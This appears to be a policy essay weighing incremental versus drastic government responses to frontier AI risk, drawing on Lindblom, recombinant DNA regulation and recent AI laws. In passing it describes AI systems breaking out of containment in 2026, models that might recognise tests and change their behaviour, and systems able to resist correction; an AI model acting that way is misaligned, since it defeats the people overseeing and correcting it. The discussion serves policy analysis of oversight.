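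These findings predate ChatGPT and concern hiring, policing and insurance, so they are only indirect evidence about frontier models. The survey's response rate was about 2%, and the case studies omitted failed bills. Later research on public opinion is mixed. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and noted that AI had not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which North Americans' beliefs about AI's economic effects tended to follow existing political divisions. If AI becomes a party issue, more measures may end as the reporting duty did, whether or not anyone solves alignment.

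### Why the record cannot settle the cause

To measure the effect of a missing solution, we would want to compare governments that had a solution with governments that did not. No such comparison exists. We can compare alignment with other problems, but those problems usually differ in many other ways too, as the deepfake law shows.

There are also too few governments to tell the possible causes apart. Six causes, each present or absent, can combine in 2^6 = 64 ways, but about ten governments account for nearly all the measures. These governments copied thresholds and parts of laws from one another, so they did not act independently. If three governments adopt the same mild rule, they may have faced the same obstacle separately, or two may have copied the third.

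Internal documents would help most, especially papers in which officials set out options for ministers or governors. Suppose officials drafted a binding rule on loss of control and then rejected it. If they wrote that nobody knew how to check compliance, that would support the lack of a solution as the cause. If they wrote that a company had threatened to withhold its models, that would support lobbying, and if they asked for more proof of danger, that would support uncertainty. But British cabinet papers normally stay closed for 20 years, and the public cannot request records from Biden's White House until January 2030.

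Researchers could compare successive drafts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European Code of Practice with dated records of who met the people drafting them. These records will be incomplete, because companies have reasons to hide their influence. *Exploring the Influence of Big Tech Lobbying on Canadian Tech Policy* (2026) describes methods of influence that often appear designed to hide the full scale of that influence. Official explanations can also mislead. A study of 854 federal rules, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that about two-thirds of the times agencies referred to public comments, they made no accompanying change to the binding text.

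The most informative comparison may come if researchers find a reliable way to check whether a model is pursuing unintended goals. Governments could then require that check without having to define an "unreasonable" risk. If they adopted firm rules soon afterwards, with the same parties in power and the same companies objecting, that would be good evidence that they had taken small steps because they lacked such a method. If they still asked only for disclosure, the other explanations would look more plausible.

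## Do small steps suit a danger that may not be correctable?

A government can repeal a rule that turns out badly, but it cannot undo everything that happened while the rule was in force. If voluntary promises prove too weak, for example, it can replace them with a law, but if someone has stolen the weights of a dangerous model in the meantime, the law cannot bring back the copies.

Loss of control would be an especially hard mistake to correct. After a chemical leak or a bank failure, officials are still in charge and can apply what they learn. If people could no longer shut down an AI system that was working against them, they would have lost the ability to make the correction. The case for small steps depends on how likely this is, and experts disagree about that.

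A large step can also keep more options open than a small one. A ban on training more powerful models would be hard to agree on and hard to lift, but developers could still train the same models a few years later. The ban would also do permanent harm, such as the deaths of patients whom a delayed medicine would have saved. Acting and waiting can both do irreversible harm, so the choice depends on how large and how likely each harm is.

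### The critics of muddling through

The Israeli political scientist Yehezkel Dror argued in 1964 that Lindblom's method of small changes works only if the results of existing policy are already broadly satisfactory, and if both the problems and the means of dealing with them stay much the same over time. Otherwise, he thought, Lindblom's theory gave officials an excuse for inertia.

Frontier AI met none of these conditions in 2023. Governments had hardly any policy on it to adjust, and each generation of models brought new abilities and made old tests less useful. Officials found familiar tools, such as product-safety law in Europe and industrial surveys in the United States, but these came with old assumptions, such as the European focus on the day a product goes on sale. Dror's objection is persuasive here, although it doesn't give officials an alternative.

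The sociologist Amitai Etzioni accepted small steps but thought they needed a framework. According to the textbook chapter *Policy Adoption*, he argued in 1967 that incrementalism cannot account for fundamental decisions, such as a declaration of war, which are rare but set the context for many small ones. He also thought small adjustments would favour powerful, well-organised interests.

Etzioni called his alternative "mixed scanning" and explained it with weather satellites. An incrementalist would watch the places where storms had recently formed, and perhaps a few nearby regions, and would miss a storm that began somewhere unexpected. Photographing the whole sky in detail would produce more data than anyone could use. Etzioni would use one camera to scan the whole sky in low detail and a second to examine whatever looked suspicious. The American testing centre's instruction to focus on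 "demonstrable" risks resembles the incrementalist approach, because it directs attention to dangers that have already appeared. The European Code of Practice is closer to mixed scanning, since it requires some open-ended testing for behaviour nobody predicted.

Some goals may also be impossible to reach in small steps. Schulman (1975) called policies with such goals "indivisible" in *Nonincremental Policy Making*, and used crewed space exploration as his example. A school grant programme cut to a tenth of its size can still do some good, but a Moon programme cut to a tenth would not land anyone on the Moon.

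If alignment research is indivisible in this sense, Britain's 60 grants averaging £450,000 may achieve very little, but nobody knows whether it is. The Apollo engineers knew roughly what they had to build, whereas alignment researchers do not know which approach will work, which is a good reason to fund many small attempts. Schulman's point applies more clearly to an international halt on AI development. A halt that binds only some of the leading developers might delay the danger, but it would not stop the others from creating it.

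Lustick (1980), in *Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism*, described four conditions that make small, uncoordinated steps less useful for coping with uncertainty. He argued that these conditions were implicit in the logic of muddling through, so anyone who accepts Lindblom's reasoning should also accept its limits. Lustick used the conditions to explain why relatively centralised, planned organisations develop in some complex settings. His argument makes it difficult to defend small steps on AI simply by saying that AI is complex and uncertain. A defender also has to show that trial and error can reduce this particular uncertainty.

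### Lindblom's reply

Lindblom answered his critics in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979). He agreed that governments should do better, but argued that for complex problems this usually means "practicing incrementalism more skillfully and turning away from it only rarely" (quoted in the blog post *Skilled Muddling*). He thought large, carefully planned changes were usually politically out of reach because too many groups could block them. He argued that small changes provoked less resistance, so governments could make them quickly. He blamed slow progress in the United States on the number of people who could veto a change, and expected those vetoes to stop large reforms even more often than small ones.

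California's experience supports the case for small steps. Newsom vetoed the strict SB 1047, and a year later he signed the narrower SB 53. If the state had insisted on the strict version, it might have ended up with no frontier-safety law.

However, a measure that is likely to become law may still be inadequate. Lindblom's reply allows for rare exceptions, and the dispute over AI is about whether it is one of them. *Skilled Muddling* compares good incrementalists to rock climbers, who test each hold before putting their weight on it. The comparison is useful because climbers also protect themselves against catastrophic falls with a rope, so they can learn from a slip.

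### How regulators made errors survivable

Two of Lindblom's followers, Morone and Woodhouse, tried to work out what safeguards small steps need when errors could be catastrophic. Both had worked for him at Yale, and they dedicated *Averting Catastrophe* (1988) to him. They studied how the United States had dealt with toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, ozone depletion and the greenhouse effect. They concluded that ordinary trial and error works well under two conditions: the effects of errors must be bearably mild, and officials must receive intelligible feedback fairly soon after they adopt a policy.

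For cases where one of these conditions is missing, Morone and Woodhouse recommended changing the situation until trial and error became safe enough to use. They advised against replacing trial and error with a thorough analysis of every risk, because such an analysis needs information that officials lack.

The best example they found was research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists splice genetic material from one organism into another. In the mid-1970s people feared that this would create new epidemic diseases. The National Institutes of Health used five strategies:

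1. Protect against the worst outcome. The institutes prohibited six classes of experiment and required containment for the rest. Laboratories needed physical barriers, and researchers had to use organisms that were unlikely to establish themselves outside.
2. Err on the side of caution. The rules were strict before anyone had shown that the research was dangerous, and people who wanted to do it had to show that it was safe.
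3. Test the danger. Scientists deliberately simulated worst-case scenarios under controlled conditions.
4. Learn from experience. Regulators watched what happened as researchers carried out more experiments.
5. Set priorities. The first tests concentrated on the worst possibilities and on the bacterium that laboratories used most often.

As the results came in, the institutes relaxed the rules in stages, eventually lifting all the prohibitions and most of the containment requirements. By then, thousands of experiments had caused no known health problems.

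Nuclear regulators had a harder task. They first relied on a containment building to hold whatever a damaged reactor released. After 1966, when reactors had become too large to guarantee that containment would work, regulators had to concentrate on preventing a core from melting. They had to anticipate every serious fault, with no agreed point at which to stop adding precautions. In the early 1980s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tried to define how safe a reactor had to be. People disagreed even about whether to compare reactors with cars, since drivers have some control over their own risk and road accidents kill a few people at a time. Newsom and Hochul faced a similar difficulty with bills that banned "unreasonable" risk.

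AI resembles nuclear power after 1966 more than recombinant DNA, because the break-outs of 2026 showed that developers could not rely on containment. AI is also harder to test. The British institute's tests with safeguards switched off are close to the worst-case experiments of the 1970s, but an AI model, unlike a bacterium, might recognise a test and change its behaviour.

Regulators of recombinant DNA research began with prohibitions and relaxed them as evidence of safety arrived, whereas most governments let AI developers proceed and planned to tighten the rules if evidence of danger arrived. Starting with prohibitions risks losing some useful research, while waiting for evidence of danger risks learning about the danger too late.

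The historical record is less reassuring than it may seem. Morone and Woodhouse covered only civilian technologies in the United States, and they accepted that the country had partly been lucky and that some harm might not have appeared yet. For cases where errors would be catastrophic and feedback unavailable, they suggested little beyond having officials rehearse crises in simulations, as pilots do. They also worried about the greenhouse effect, because gases already in the air might cause further warming, making more damage unavoidable by the time any was plain.

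### How many chances would a government get?

Feedback is useful only if a government has time to act on it. If a dangerous capability will arrive in T months, and a government needs c months to adopt a measure, see how it works and adopt the next one, the government gets roughly T/c chances to correct itself.

California gives a realistic value for c. Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. That bill failed, and its successor, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, almost 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced. Those months include no experience of a law in operation. The first official summary of incidents under SB 53 is due on 1 January 2027, which makes the full cycle about 35 months.

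We can use 24 months as a short forecast of T and 120 months as a long one. The first is the lower end of Amodei's 2023 forecast about AI-assisted biological attacks. The second comes from *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance whose argument is based on a real possibility that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution will arrive within ten years. The two forecasts concern different capabilities, and we use them only as plausible lengths of time.

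| Interval used as the policy cycle | c (months) | Chances if T = 24 | Chances if T = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order to the compulsory survey of developers, 2023–2024 | 3 | 8.0 | 40.0 |
| First US limits on AI chip exports to their revision, 2022–2023 | 12 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| SB 1047's introduction to SB 53's entry into force, 2024–2026 | 23 | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| SB 1047's introduction to the first summary of incidents, 2024–2027 | 35 | 0.7 | 3.4 |
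| EU AI Act's proposal to enforcement of its frontier duties, 2021–2026 | 63 | 0.4 | 1.9 |

A value below one means that the danger arrives before the government has completed a cycle. On the short forecast, a legislature working at California's speed can pass one law but has no chance to improve it using official evidence. On the long forecast, it gets three to five attempts, enough to make incrementalism reasonable. Agencies that already have legal powers can act much faster, although the three-month survey led to no known correction.

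The calculation treats T as known, but it is uncertain. If the short and long forecasts are equally likely, the average is 72 months, or about three Californian cycles of 23 months. But in half of all cases, a government that planned for three cycles would have time for only one. A government should plan for the short forecast if running out of time would be catastrophic, and can give the average more weight if it would only be expensive.

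AI models also improve during each cycle. The British institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about thirtyfold in 23 months. If legislators drafted a bill around the models of the day, far more capable models would be in use by the time it took effect.

Not every opportunity for correction leads to one. Of the 11 changes to AI measures listed earlier, three were corrections, counting California's proposal. If every cycle had a 3 in 11 chance of correcting an error, independently of the others, a government would have a 27% chance of a correction in one cycle and an 80% chance of at least one in five. Only California's proposal would change what frontier developers must do. Counting that one alone gives a 1 in 11 chance per cycle, and the figures fall to 9% and 38%. Eleven changes are far too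 few for a reliable rate, but they show why counting opportunities makes governments look more capable of learning than they have been.

Other omissions make the result too pessimistic. Legislators can move faster after a frightening event, and several governments can try different measures at once. The Manhattan Project similarly pursued several methods of enriching uranium at the same time because it could not wait for one to fail before trying the next. American states could do the same for AI, but New York and Illinois mostly copied California.

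The calculation also assumes that the dangerous capability appears without warning. Milder incidents may come first, as they did in 2026, and prompt corrections before the worst can happen. Finally, the calculation treats T as beyond governments' influence, although a rule that slowed AI development would lengthen T.

### Four strategies for AI

Governments could revise their rules faster, prepare to act quickly later, make errors easier to survive, or postpone the danger. Each option has advocates.

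*If-then commitments* are meant to speed up revision. A developer promises that if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability, it will apply certain safeguards or stop. Most company safety frameworks are built from such promises. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that companies should develop them as they develop products, by releasing an early version, finding its faults and improving it. Other industries took decades to build reliable methods of managing risk. Requiring the same rigour from AI companies immediately would, he thinks, lead them to put off managing risk. He would therefore judge a framework less by its rigour than by how often the company revises it and whether the company resolves the questions it left open.

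Karnofsky accepts that governments cannot easily copy this approach, because every amendment to a law starts a new political fight. He suggests laws that require companies' frameworks to have general features, such as outside audits, but leave the details to the companies. He also suggests safety institutes with limited powers, which legislators could strengthen if the institutes earned their trust. SB 53 later followed much of this advice but did not require outside audits.

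Karnofsky's argument against waiting for perfect methods is convincing, but revising a promise quickly is useful only if the revisions fix its faults. A company under commercial pressure may treat an inconvenient threshold as an error. The promise also fails if nobody notices in time that a model has met the condition that triggers it. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. These ties are relevant because his proposal leaves so much to AI companies, though they do not refute his argument.

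Winter and Bullock use the term *radical optionality* for building up the state's ability to regulate AI while delaying heavy rules. Bullock had earlier defended Biden's reporting duty, which fits the strategy well because it gave officials information and placed little burden on companies. They argue that governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. Rules also tend to stay in place once adopted. But recruiting experts, arranging secure tests and drafting flexible legal powers takes years, so a government that begins only when the danger is obvious will be too late.

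The strategy is radical in its spending. Winter and Bullock think governments should accept almost any financial cost, because even a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would justify the money many times over. By that standard, the American testing centre's budget of about $15 million a year is far too small.

Research on earlier technologies supports part of Winter and Bullock's case for radical optionality. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, formal attempts to assess new technologies in advance have rarely guided decisions as intended and have sometimes become empty procedure. But the article also notes that regulators without reliable advance knowledge are often left trying to catch up with technologies already in use. This lag is a problem for radical optionality. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough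 if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. A prepared government could then act within months instead of years, but it would still have to see the danger while it could be corrected.

*Resilience* would make errors less harmful. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will probably change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt even very capable tools. They think drastic measures against superintelligence could make society less safe, for example by concentrating AI in a few companies whose failure would affect everyone. Instead, they would strengthen the defences around AI. For example, it is hard to build a model that never writes a fraudulent email, because the same text may be harmless in another setting, but email filters can block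 the fraud whether a person or a model wrote it.

Resilience helps meet Morone and Woodhouse's condition that errors should be mild, and better-defended hospitals and power grids would be worth having even if AI stopped improving. But slow adoption gives less protection against attackers, because a criminal can start using a new model long before a hospital has upgraded its computers. Resilience also does not solve the problem of a disaster from which society cannot recover. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such a disaster is speculative and that people can limit the power they give to AI systems, so the disagreement is largely about the danger itself.

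A legal halt would postpone the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humanity would have to align the first superintelligent AI correctly on the first try. Engineers normally learn from failures, but they argue that this failure would leave nobody to learn from it. In their view, tests on weaker systems could not show whether a superintelligent one is aligned, because a system able to overpower people faces different choices from one that is not. They want an international ban on developing more powerful AI, with inspectors monitoring any computing cluster more powerful than about eight of the best chips of 2024.

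Winter and Bullock object that research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states if democracies restricted it. This is a strong objection to a ban in one country, but its strength against a treaty depends on whether inspectors could detect cheating, which is easier for large clusters than for ideas about how to train models more efficiently. They also object that powerful AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, which is a stronger argument against a permanent ban than a temporary one. Finally, they see no realistic chance of such a treaty in the near future, but a step could be wise even if governments are unwilling to take it.

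Deciding when to end a temporary halt is also a problem. The National Institutes of Health could lift its prohibitions because worst-case experiments gave clear results. Nobody yet has a comparable test for whether a highly capable model is aligned, so a halt "until AI is safe" might never end, or might end when governments lose patience.

Much of this dispute depends on whether governments will get warning from smaller failures before an irreversible one. The break-outs of 2026 are evidence that they can, at least for systems not yet capable enough to resist correction. For hacking and similar dangers, quick revision, expert institutes and stronger defences are therefore a sensible response, if governments act on the warnings.

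Training a system that people might be unable to stop is closer to what Etzioni meant by a fundamental decision than to an incremental one, because waiting for feedback could mean waiting for the disaster. To make such a decision, a government could prohibit specified kinds of training until developers met a standard of proof, let other AI development continue, and adjust the prohibition as evidence arrived, as American regulators did with recombinant DNA. It would still have to define the prohibited training without relying on a compute threshold that soon goes out of date, and persuade other countries to adopt similar restrictions.
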